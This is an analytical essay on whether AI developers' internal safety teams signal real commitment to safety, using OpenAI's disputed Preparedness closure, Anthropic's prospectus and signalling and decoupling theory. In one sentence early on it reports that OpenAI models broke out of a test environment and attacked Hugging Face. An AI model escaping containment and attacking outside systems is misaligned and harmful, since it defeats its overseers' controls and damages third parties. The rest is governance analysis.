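# Whether internal safety teams are reliable signals of a firm's safety commitment

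## What outsiders can see of a company's safety team

A safety team is a named unit inside a firm whose main job is to find or reduce harm from the firm's products. Large artificial intelligence (AI) developers have opened, merged, renamed and closed such units in recent years, and outsiders often treat the news as evidence of how much a company cares about safety. Scholars and commentators disagree about whether they should. Their arguments draw on the economics of signalling, the sociology of organisations, research on banks and other employers, and what AI companies have done.

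Outsiders sometimes treat the closing of a safety team as evidence about a company's commitment to safety. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. Weeks earlier, some of those models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) relayed the report and presented the timing as the main point. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, concluded that after so many closures, this one could hardly be put down to organisational coincidence. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past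 Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents that does not represent the OECD's views, classifies the reported closing as an "AI Hazard" because losing dedicated oversight plausibly makes later incidents more likely.

An OpenAI spokesperson then told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin added a note conceding that her outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The technology site Engadget apologised to its readers and rewrote its headline. Its corrected article, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), reports that the only change was that the team's head had left that post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin wrote her note.

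Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now answer for biological risk and for cyber risk. Constantin's original article complained that no single team had a full view of the risks any more, and OpenAI replied that all these people report to one head of safety. The dispute is therefore largely about whether that arrangement counts as a team. Neither side addressed whether OpenAI had become more or less willing to hold back a dangerous model, which is presumably what readers cared about.

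### Structure and conduct

"Safety commitment" here means a firm's readiness to give up revenue, speed or capability to reduce risk. The best evidence of it is the firm's conduct when safety conflicts with another goal, such as whether it goes ahead with a launch after finding a worrying test result a week beforehand. Conduct is separate from structure, which consists of the units, posts, headcount and reporting lines that one could draw on an organisation chart.

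Outsiders judge a company by the structure of its safety teams because they see little of how it behaves. A team has a name, a leader and a founding date, and a reporter can ask whether it still exists. But companies disclose almost nothing about how much computing power a safety team requested and received, which warnings managers overruled, or how close a release came to being postponed. Some of this is hidden even from their own staff. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes a former OpenAI employee who called the details of safety procedures "very siloed" and had trouble finding out, even from inside, which promises the company had made and whether it was keeping them. A company spokesperson also told the newsletter that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which judges what precautions a model needs, had been under a new leader for two months. OpenAI had not announced the change.

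A fact of this sort is a signal, which outsiders can observe and use to infer something they can't observe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) explains this with a coin toss. One player sees how the coin landed and sends a message to another player, who sees only the message. The message has meaning only to the extent that it correlates with the result, so if the sender transmits the same message either way, the receiver learns nothing. Rosenstock argues that an AI company's declaration of good intentions therefore signals good intentions only if the companies that make such declarations also tend to behave well.

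She adds that companies can't choose which of their visible acts outsiders will interpret. These acts can mislead outsiders without any dishonesty, since the company may have meant nothing by them. If a manager moves twelve people to another floor's budget because two groups kept duplicating each other's tests, the press will interpret the move as a statement about safety.

Structure and conduct can come apart, and organisational sociologists have a word for the gap. "Decoupling" is a mismatch between an organisation's formal structures or policies and its daily practice. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, looked for it in technology companies by interviewing 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics. They note that a firm which pays for such roles may thereby signal that it takes AI's effects on society seriously. Their interviewees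 had often succeeded in setting up review processes, documents and tools. But the authors still found significant decoupling between those practices and any change in the direction of products. (Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common the problem is, and ethics staff may see their own influence in a gloomier light than product managers would.)

A company's conduct can also show a commitment to safety that its organisation chart does not. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic calls this legal form "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Later in the filing,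 according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay is much more direct evidence of commitment than a legal form, but outsiders still depend on the company's own account and would need to know what the company gave up by delaying.

### Units that share the word "safety"

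Headlines about "the safety team" cover at least five kinds of body, and the loss of each would mean something different.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Long-term alignment researchers look for methods that would still work on systems much more capable than present ones, and they mostly produce papers and experiments. If a firm closed its long-term alignment team, its next release would probably look the same. The loss would affect systems built years later, so this is the easiest kind of unit to cut without anyone noticing a difference in the products.

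Some safety teams test for dangerous capabilities, as Preparedness does at OpenAI. Before a model's release, its staff test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or speed up the development of the model's successors. Ending that work would remove findings that could give managers a reason to stop a launch. If OpenAI divided the work among other teams, the tests would continue, but nobody might consider the results together.

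Product safeguards and content moderation, which many firms call "trust and safety," deal with harm that is happening now. This work includes limiting what a chatbot will answer, banning abusive accounts, and handling complaints. If a firm closed its trust and safety team, users would notice more scams and harassment within weeks, so the firm has a commercial motive to keep the team whatever its attitude to larger risks.

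Responsible-AI or ethics groups usually advise product teams on matters such as fairness, privacy and documentation. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these advisers lacked authority over the product and were most successful when they could present a concern as a compliance or quality issue. The effect of losing such a group therefore depends on how often its advice had been taken.

Board committees consist of a few directors, not staff, who meet from time to time to review management's decisions about safety. Abolishing the committee would remove a check on the chief executive without ending any research or testing. Anthropic has a similar arrangement in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the firm and can generally elect and remove the directors who are to make up a majority of the board. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, doubts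 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust should count as a safety institution, and says it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Reporters do confuse safety research teams with communications teams, partly because of the language companies use. OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company dissolved early in 2026, had about seven members. Its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, used OpenAI's own description, saying that the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a group that explained the mission to employees and the public, with some duty to keep internal operations true to it.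 A reader of Ropek would classify the team as alignment research, while a reader of Data Phoenix would classify it mostly as communications. This confusion also affects counts of closed safety teams. Adnkronos listed three units that OpenAI had shut before Preparedness, then called Preparedness the third to close, which may be a slip but would be correct if mission alignment were left out.

### Formation, size and dissolution

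Outsiders can see that a company has formed a safety team, roughly how big the team is, and that the company has dissolved it. They learn each of these from a different source.

Outsiders can easily see when a company forms a safety team because the company announces it, on its website or through its chief executive. Sam Altman of OpenAI did this in September 2024, when he named the leader of the mission alignment team. Such announcements normally include the team's purpose and the name of its head. Job adverts add detail on the team's intended work and whom it reports to, and they can reveal a new team before the company announces it.

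The size of a safety team is harder to establish, and every source for it has a flaw. Job adverts show posts that a firm wants to fill, which could mean that it is growing or that people keep leaving. Author lists on research papers miss staff who do not publish and include collaborators from other teams and universities. Former employees give journalists figures from memory. Court filings are better in one respect, because a lawsuit can force a company to produce e-mails, budgets and sworn testimony that it would not post. But they cover only the points in dispute and usually arrive long after the decisions. Published counts differ even for a unit as small as the mission alignment team, which had seven people according to Platformer and "six-to-seven" according to Data Phoenix.

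News that a safety team has been dissolved tends to come from someone other than the company. Platformer broke the mission alignment story as an exclusive, some weeks after the event. A departing leader revealed the end of another OpenAI group, on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), in an announcement about himself, as *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* recounts. The Preparedness report appeared about two weeks after the supposed date. Outsiders get a skewed picture because a company announces a new team on the day it chooses and in the most favourable terms, while the timing and wording of news about a closure are often set by leakers or departing staff, who may be unhappy with the company. Outsiders may hear nothing when a team of thirty shrinks to ten and keeps its name.

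"Closed" can also mean either that the work ended or that it was absorbed, with the unit's people and tasks moved to other teams. Some changes that could matter just as much don't involve opening or closing a team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president. A merger like that can change who is able to overrule whom even if every researcher keeps the same job.

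### Who reads these facts, and what they must decide

Journalists have the least time. They must decide whether an unconfirmed report that a safety team has closed is reliable enough to print, and which verb to use in the headline. They can correct a mistake the next day, as Engadget did.

Regulators' mistakes about a company's safety team last longer than other outsiders' mistakes do. With few inspectors and many firms, a regulator has to decide where it can rely on a company's own controls and where it should inspect for itself. Ahlawat and colleagues point out that rules which rely on internal compliance depend on whether the staff inside have any power. If a regulator counts a powerless team as a control, the firm is in effect unsupervised.

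Investors have to consider a company's safety commitment when they value it, because that commitment may prevent a ruinous accident but may also reduce sales. They have little evidence to judge it by. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a sceptical Los Angeles Times column, counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the 318 pages of Anthropic's prospectus and complains that shareholders must take the founders' good intentions on faith. Independent raters, which publish comparative safety grades, have to use the same limited information to score every company by the same standard. Job applicants, who are deciding where to spend several years of their lives, can at least question the people they would work with, which most other outsiders cannot do.

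Rosenstock observes that different audiences can interpret the same public signal differently. This gives companies a reason to overstate their commitment to safety to some audiences and understate it to others. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the firm's "willingness to pay real costs for safety" because the company wants investors to see a normal business. If he is right, someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate Anthropic's commitment. Someone who read only a company's recruitment pages would be more likely to overestimate its commitment.

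People disagree about what outsiders should conclude from a company's safety team. Some consider the team a credible signal because it costs money and brings in people who may object or resign in public, both of which a firm that did not care about safety would rather avoid. Others think safety teams are mainly for show, set up to satisfy outsiders while decisions about products go on much as before. A third view is that safety work belongs with the engineers who build the product, so a firm can do without a separate department, or close the one it has, and be no less safe.

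## The argument that a safety team is a credible signal

The expense of a safety team is evidence of commitment only if there is reason to think the team costs an uncommitted firm more than a committed one. A team costs its staff's salaries, and much more if they can hold up a launch. People who treat this expense as evidence of commitment reason that a firm that didn't care about safety would spend the money on something else. But an uncommitted firm would also pay for a team if the reputation it gained were worth more than the expense. The standard account of why the difference in cost matters comes from labour economics.

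### Spence's model of hiring

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell good applicants from poor ones when it doesn't learn what they can do until it has hired them. Applicants have some characteristics they can't change, such as age, which Spence calls indices, and others they can change at a cost, such as education, which he calls signals. A company chooses whether to have a safety team, so in his terms the team is a signal, while the company's founding year is an index.

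His numerical example has two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive kind *y* and the more productive kind *y*/2, counting both money and effort. Education does not make either kind more productive. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least *y\** units is the more productive kind, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Workers will then choose either zero or *y\** units, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage.

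A less productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so she skips it when *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so she gets it when *y\** is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, which confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this a separating outcome, meaning that different kinds of sender send different signals.

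This argument depends on education costing the two kinds of worker different amounts. If it cost both the same, any amount worth buying for one would be worth buying for the other. Spence also describes a pooling outcome, in which both kinds get the same qualification because employers would pay them less without it. Employers then learn nothing from the qualification, even though the workers paid for it, so expense alone doesn't show that a signal means anything.

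In Spence's model, an employer keeps hiring, sees how its hires perform, and corrects its beliefs. This transfers badly to AI companies, because outsiders learn about a company's commitment only when safety and another goal conflict in public, which may not happen for years. Until then, they could misread safety teams without finding out.

### The same model with a safety team

Suppose a reputation for commitment is worth 10 to any firm, perhaps through easier hiring and gentler regulation. Each unit of team size reduces a committed firm's net benefit by 1 and an uncommitted firm's by 2. Both firms pay the same salaries, but the team sometimes delays products, which is worse for the uncommitted firm because it values the products more and the avoided harm less. Outsiders believe a firm is committed if and only if its team is at least size *s*.

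An uncommitted firm gains 10 − 2*s* by building a team of size *s*, so it won't build one if *s* is above 5. A committed firm gains 10 − *s*, so it is willing to go up to 10. A threshold between 5 and 10 therefore separates the two. If outsiders look for a team of 7, the committed firm gains 3 by building one, while the uncommitted firm would lose 4. If they are satisfied with a team of 3, both firms build one and outsiders can't tell which is committed.

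Now suppose managers take away the team's power to delay anything. Both firms then pay only salaries, at 1 per unit. The uncommitted firm goes without a team only if *s* is at least 10, and the committed firm has one only if *s* is at most 10, so the firms separate only if *s* is exactly 10. At that point neither firm gains or loses by having a team, so they have no incentive to make the choices that would separate them. Spence draws the same conclusion about his own model, where employers could never learn anything useful from education if its costs were equal for all workers.

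A safety team that reflects a firm's commitment to safety can have the same headcount and payroll as one that doesn't, so an outsider can't tell them apart by counting staff.

The separating range also depends on how much a reputation for commitment is worth. Before a share offering, it might be worth 100 instead of 10, and the range would then be 50 to 100. A team of 7 would no longer distinguish the committed firm, because it would cost the uncommitted firm 14 and bring it 100.

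| Worth of the reputation | Cost per unit to a committed firm | Cost per unit to an uncommitted firm | Team sizes that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | only 10, a tie |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 50 to 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | only 100, a tie |

In general, the range runs from the value of the reputation divided by the uncommitted firm's unit cost to that value divided by the committed firm's unit cost. This assumes that both firms value the reputation equally, which they may not. If the uncommitted firm had more to fear from regulators and valued the reputation at 20, while the committed firm still valued it at 10, both would be willing to build a team of up to 10, and the range would close. So anyone who defends safety teams as signals has to claim that a team costs an uncommitted firm more *relative to what the firm gains from it*, which is harder to establish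 than a difference in cost alone.

Small teams can become the kind of empty requirement that Spence describes. Suppose half of all firms are committed, and outsiders treat any firm with a team as average, which is worth 5 to the firm, but give nothing to a firm without one. An uncommitted firm will then pay for a team of up to 2.5. If outsiders expect a team of two, every firm will have one to avoid losing that benefit, so having a team won't show whether a firm is committed.

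### What kind of cost a team is

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI policy. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This differs somewhat from Spence's model, in which workers bear the cost of their education whatever they do afterwards, and the signal works because education is more costly for less productive workers.

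The report's list of mechanisms is broader than its definition. The list comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which studies how states make threats credible. Quek sorts costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterward. That gives four combinations, and a safety team can involve all of them.

| Mechanism | When the firm pays | Does the price depend on keeping its word? | Example in a safety team |
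|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Recruitment fees, a test laboratory |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Salaries, year after year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the firm pays if it backs down | A public pledge of computing power |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the firm recovers the cost if it follows through | Test tools that make every later safety check cheaper |

Hiring a safety team is mostly an installment cost, because recruitment fees are sunk but small beside future salaries. Quek illustrates the two kinds of cost with a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Construction is a sunk cost, and upkeep is an installment cost. He distinguishes upkeep that the sender can't escape, perhaps because dismantling the base would cost more than running it, from upkeep that the sender could stop paying. The second kind may need support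 from another mechanism, such as tied hands, to be credible. Salaries are of this kind, since a firm can dismiss its safety staff next year. A large team is therefore good evidence of what the firm is spending now, but much weaker evidence of what it will spend when the team becomes inconvenient.

A public pledge of computing power, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% for research on controlling very capable systems, binds the firm only if outsiders can find out whether it delivered. Otherwise, the firm loses little by breaking it. Computing power has one advantage over salaries as a signal, because a firm can use the same chips to train and run its products. Giving them to safety researchers is therefore a greater sacrifice for a firm that cares more about products, which is the difference in cost that Spence's argument requires.

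A firm loses nothing by giving its safety team a standing veto over releases until the team uses it. When the team blocks a launch, the firm can obey and lose sales, or override the team and face whatever penalties staff and outsiders impose. Those penalties are a case of tied hands, but only if people hear about the override. The lost sales produced the gap between 1 and 2 in the invented example, because an uncommitted firm expects to want more launches that the team would block.

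A firm that builds test tools before it needs them is paying a reducible cost. The tools save it money on each test if it goes on to test every model, but the investment is wasted if it doesn't. Quek compares this to taking graduate courses as an undergraduate to show that one is serious about a doctorate.

He also tested how 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017, responded to the four mechanisms. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat much more credible, but a low cost was no more convincing than none. Only reducible costs made a difference at the low level as well.

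If people judged companies the same way, a token team would persuade nobody, while a modest investment that would help the company keep its promise might. But the participants were members of the public reading about invented countries, and the experiments measured what they found credible, not whether their judgments were correct.

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argues that sending a credible signal must hurt a hypothetical dishonest sender, but need not hurt an honest one. In coercive bargaining, a state wants to look determined to fight, and it can often find signals that only a weak state would mind sending. In reassurance, a state wants to show that its goals are compatible with someone else's, and the main signals usually hurt honest senders too because they leave the state more exposed. Honest states then hesitate to send them, which makes it easier for a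 dishonest state to pass as an honest one.

An AI company that wants people to trust it with a dangerous technology is attempting something much closer to reassurance. Yoder's argument is about states, so it applies only loosely to companies, which have a government that can enforce some of their promises. It still suggests that outsiders should be slow to condemn a small company for lacking a safety team. The founders may be committed to safety but unable to accept the delay while a rival releases its product.

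Outsiders also have to guess at the costs, because nobody publishes them. The figures of 1 and 2 were invented. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about a signal's costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries.

A company also sends many signals at once, and they may contradict each other. In their case study of AI companies, the CSET researchers discuss the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and the tests it had run. Researchers received the card well, but it seems to have been less effective as a broader sign of commitment, because people paid far more attention to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The case study contrasts this with Anthropic, which had held back its own chatbot until a competitor released a similar one. A safety team could easily be overshadowed in the same way, because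 one hurried launch may influence outsiders more than the team does, however much the company spends on it.

### Objectors, witnesses and promises

The case for safety teams as signals rests on the people who join them as well as on delay and payroll. Those who apply tend to care about safety, and some will object when managers ignore a warning, first in meetings and then perhaps by resigning and saying why. A firm that intends to ignore warnings should expect more objections than one that intends to heed them.

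The risk of leaks and angry resignations brings back a difference in cost even where the team has no formal power. In the version of the example where both firms pay only salaries, suppose this risk adds an expected cost of 0.5 per unit at the uncommitted firm and nothing at the committed one. The unit cost is then 1 for the committed firm and 1.5 for the uncommitted one, and team sizes from about 6.7 to 10 separate the firms again. This is probably the best answer to the claim that a team without a veto is worthless as a signal.

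How credible a signal a safety team is depends on whom the firm hires. An uncommitted firm can choose agreeable people, give them narrow tasks, and write contracts that make it expensive to speak out. Outsiders should therefore consider who is on the team as well as how large it is. For an uncommitted firm, a researcher who has already resigned from another company over safety is a riskier hire than a new graduate whose visa depends on the job.

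Safety staff can also tell outsiders what happens inside a firm, because they see test results and hear what managers decide to do about them, and some of them eventually leave. The departing leader of OpenAI's group on readiness for artificial general intelligence, for example, revealed that the company had closed the group. Organisational changes like this are the easiest thing for a former employee to discuss. An account of managers overruling a safety warning would be more informative, but it is also much more likely to fall under a confidentiality agreement, and the employee may have no documents to support it.

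A company that announces a safety team also makes a public promise, and journalists can check a year later whether the team did what the company said it would. Spence remarks that in his model the cost of a signal stands in for reputation, because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. AI companies release new models every few months under the same name, so they do have a reputation to lose, and a published promise puts it at greater risk.

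Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists the company's public promises, which critics can hold it to, and separates those required by law from those that are voluntary. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is how the company meets its duties under SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI that a regulator can enforce. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models grow more capable, remains voluntary, so it binds the company only as far as breaking or rewriting it would be embarrassing.

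In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Laird, in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, judged the new text "a long way short" of the old undertaking to stop work if its models became too dangerous. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, concedes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to make this change, but concludes that what remains is "only statements of intent". It also supports treating promises as signals, arguing that Anthropic's softly binding commitments had been very good for safety while the company acted as though breaking them would have serious consequences. On that reading, the commitments constrained Anthropic for a while, and then it publicly released itself from them, evidently willing to accept the consequences.

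Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why promises about powerful AI are especially prone to this. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use such systems to threaten their survival. One difficulty is a power shift, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow until they exceed the losses, so an aggressive government could behave well, wait, and then renege. The other is a type shift, in which the government's own aims change because new people take over or the existing leaders change their minds. Both could happen at a company. The prize that rises from 10 to 100 is a small version of the first. A new chief executive could bring about the second even if everyone on the safety team stayed, and a signal that was accurate when the company sent it would then become misleading.

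### How easy the signal is to fake, and how it wears out

Rosenstock puts the question about cost another way, asking how hard it would be to send a signal successfully without the thing it stands for. In one of her examples, a gazelle shows a predator that it is agile and hard to catch by leaping high, which a slow gazelle can't do. In another, a poisonous frog's bright colours warn predators off, but some harmless frogs have them too. She treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing, since either can keep dishonest senders away.

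A safety team has features of both sorts. Anyone can copy the name, the web page and the job titles, but it is much harder for a company to fake a dated record showing that its team asked for and got a delay that let a competitor launch first. Part of the difficulty is that "safety" is a vague word. Rosenstock observes that sellers can cheat more easily without being caught when a measure is vague, such as a "bushel" rather than a kilogram, because small changes in usage go unnoticed. A company similarly stretches the meaning of "safety" when it moves a few people from public relations into its safety team.

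She also expects signals to become less reliable once people reward them. Her example is a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which was meant to reduce the number of cobras but led people to breed them. The general principle is Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If investors or independent raters gave companies points for the size of their safety teams, companies would describe more of their employees as safety staff.

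Online job platforms show how a signal can decay. MIT IDE's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes how some platforms let freelancers state how many hours a week they had for new work. At first, those who claimed many hours received more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers said they were available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and those who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. The statement was free to make and brought in work, so nearly everyone made it. A safety team costs money, which should slow the decay.

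Technology can also make a signal easier to produce after people have learned to rely on it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investment, starts from Spence's condition that signals are credible because some people need more effort and knowledge to produce them than others do, and argues that generative AI makes them far easier to produce. If AI systems can draft most of a firm's safety policies and risk reports, outsiders have less reason to take a thick report as proof that many careful people worked on it. This arguably makes the staff a better signal than their publications, at least for now.

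Spence also notes that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may stop distinguishing anyone. Some safety work has the same problem. A team that stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases or insulting customers makes a better product, so even a firm with no interest in safety would pay for it out of the product budget. Such work may be very valuable, but it can't show that a firm would give anything up for safety.

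Even withholding a product may pay for itself through publicity. When Anthropic said in 2026 that it wouldn't release its Mythos model because of the model's capabilities, Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won't Be Released* asked whether the earlier leaks about it had been a "de facto advertisement". Another Gizmodo writer had already said that AI companies habitually talk up a model's dangers to show how powerful it is. That doesn't establish that Anthropic was insincere, and the company presumably gave up some sales. But an outsider who wants to use the decision as a signal has to subtract the value of the publicity from the lost revenue, and the result could be a net loss or a net gain.

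Rosenstock therefore suggests looking at several indicators that a company would have to fake separately. She reports that communities of inquirers tend to find the truth more reliably when they use a variety of methods than when they settle quickly on one. She is wary of asking companies for commitments at all, since every company wants credit for making one without the expense of keeping it. She would also look at what companies reveal in the ordinary course of business and whether they agree to outside audits.

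### When talk is enough

An economist might object that the worry about cost is exaggerated, because people can also learn from free messages. In the simplest version of Rosenstock's coin game, both players gain if the receiver gets the answer right, so they soon settle on a shared language and neither has to pay to be believed. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much one side can credibly tell another when their interests only partly overlap. Its best-known example can be adapted to AI. Suppose a company knows how risky its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. A regulator doesn't know the risk but wants precautions set at the same level. The company wants them 0.1 lower, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance from the level it wants. The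 company can credibly say whether the risk is above or below 0.7, but not exactly what it is, because the regulator would expect it to understate the figure. The regulator would respond to "low" with precautions of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the company wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It therefore prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above, so it tells the truth in both cases. Finer reports become possible as the gap in interests shrinks. If the gap grows to 0.25, the regulator can learn nothing from what the company says.

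So even an announcement that costs the company nothing might inform people about its safety team, on subjects where the company and its audience want roughly the same thing. For example, a company doesn't want its own model to wreck its network, and it has little reason to mislead a regulator about which team to call in an emergency.

Cheap talk is a much less promising way to convey commitment. In the invented example, an uncommitted firm wants the reputation as much as a committed one does, so both will say whatever earns it. A defender of safety teams must therefore again rely on costs to explain why the signal is credible to regulators and investors.

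Job applicants are a partial exception. Suppose a company advertises a job whose holder has the authority to stop a launch. The advertisement costs almost nothing, and it attracts people who intend to use that authority. A firm committed to safety wants those applicants, but an uncommitted firm would have to reject them or hire them and then keep arguing with them, so it might do better to advertise a different job.

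## The argument that safety teams are mainly for show

A company might set up a safety team without weighing the costs, because people expect a serious AI company to have one. Sociologists have studied this kind of conformity since the 1970s, and their work supports the view that safety teams mostly satisfy outsiders while product decisions go on as before. Elon Musk has similarly claimed that safety departments exist to reassure outsiders, but the sociological argument can hold even if no one at the company is cynical.

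### Structures that audiences expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, questioned the usual explanation of why organisations have the departments they do, which is that departments and rules coordinate complicated work, so organisations that have them outcompete those that don't. Researchers kept finding organisations whose staff often broke the rules and failed to carry out decisions, which would be odd if departments existed mainly to control the work.

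In Meyer and Rowan's alternative account, the law, public opinion, universities and the professions establish what a proper organisation looks like, including which departments it should have. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted, whether or not anyone has checked that the departments work. Adopting the expected structure makes an organisation look responsible, which helps it get loans, investment and loyal staff, and avoid charges of negligence. Safety departments are one of Meyer and Rowan's examples. Another is the "no smoking" sign, which a company needs for its own protection even if nobody enforces it.

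These structures often conflict with efficiency. A company would work more slowly if it let every department do all that its description promises, but it would lose its good name if it abolished the department. It can avoid both problems by decoupling, which means keeping the department but separating it from the company's actual work. Managers then don't inspect the department's results closely, and people assume that their colleagues are doing what their job titles suggest. Meyer and Rowan call this a "logic of confidence and good faith".

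People who make this argument give the example of companies that employ economists whose analyses nobody may read, understand or believe. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence of their prudence. After an accident, a company could use a long risk report on an AI model in the same way.

Decoupling is easier when outsiders can't judge the results. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but they find it much harder to judge what a school or a research unit produces. The same reasoning suggests that decoupling is a greater danger in teams that test for catastrophic risks than in trust and safety teams. Users soon notice when a trust and safety team fails, but outsiders can't tell from a year without a catastrophe whether the testers were excellent or useless.

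Meyer and Rowan add that accountants, who can't measure what a safety department contributes, value it at what its staff would cost on the open market. Outsiders do much the same when they judge a company's commitment to safety by its safety payroll.

Companies in the same industry also tend to develop similar structures. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that this can happen even when each organisation is only trying to deal rationally with uncertainty. An AI company that doesn't know how to manage a new risk may sensibly copy its competitor's team. The result resembles Spence's pooling outcome, in which every firm sends the same signal, except that no firm has to calculate what a reputation for safety is worth. In either case, outsiders learn little from seeing that a company has a team.

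### Symbolic and cosmetic compliance

Vague laws can encourage structures of this kind. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination at work. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarise her argument, the law did not define discrimination precisely or set specific requirements, so companies interpreted it for themselves and created ceremonial structures and practices that undermined it. An employer could sincerely believe that its equal-opportunity office was what the law required.

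In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that internal compliance structures, such as codes of conduct and training, deter misconduct, and that they may largely serve to make a firm look legitimate and reduce its legal liability. If she is right, a firm has a financial reason to set up a compliance office whether or not it prevents misconduct, especially where courts accept the office as evidence of good faith.

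In a more recent example, European privacy rules let a company process personal data for its own "legitimate interests" but do little to define them. The company's lawyers and compliance staff are therefore the first to decide what counts, and they can choose a definition that suits their employer. Similarly, when an AI company promises to release only safe models, its own staff usually decide what the promise means.

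### Policies that are ignored and policies that don't work

The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't carry out its own policy. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applied the distinction to technology companies.

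Suppose a company requires its safety team to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. The company would be ignoring this policy if the team skipped half the models to save time. But it could also follow the policy fully without making anyone safer, if the team tested every model and managers released them all regardless of the results.

Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common. As the public demands more transparency, a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has a strong reason to carry out the policy even if the policy achieves nothing. They expected the problem to be worst where results are hard to measure, where employees champion an outside cause, and where an organisation faces conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this kind of decoupling.

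An auditor can detect policy–practice decoupling by checking whether the tests took place. Detecting means–ends decoupling would require finding out what managers did after a bad result, which companies rarely disclose.

Bromley and Powell also associated means–ends decoupling with perpetual reform, in which an organisation keeps making changes without settling into a new system. A company that repeatedly merges and renames its safety teams would fit that description, but so would one that is simply growing fast.

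### Reports from inside technology companies

Interviews with staff offer some evidence of how decoupling happens. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people doing responsible-AI work in late 2019. Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed ethics staff, as did Ahlawat and colleagues between February and July 2023. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and are under pressure to release it.

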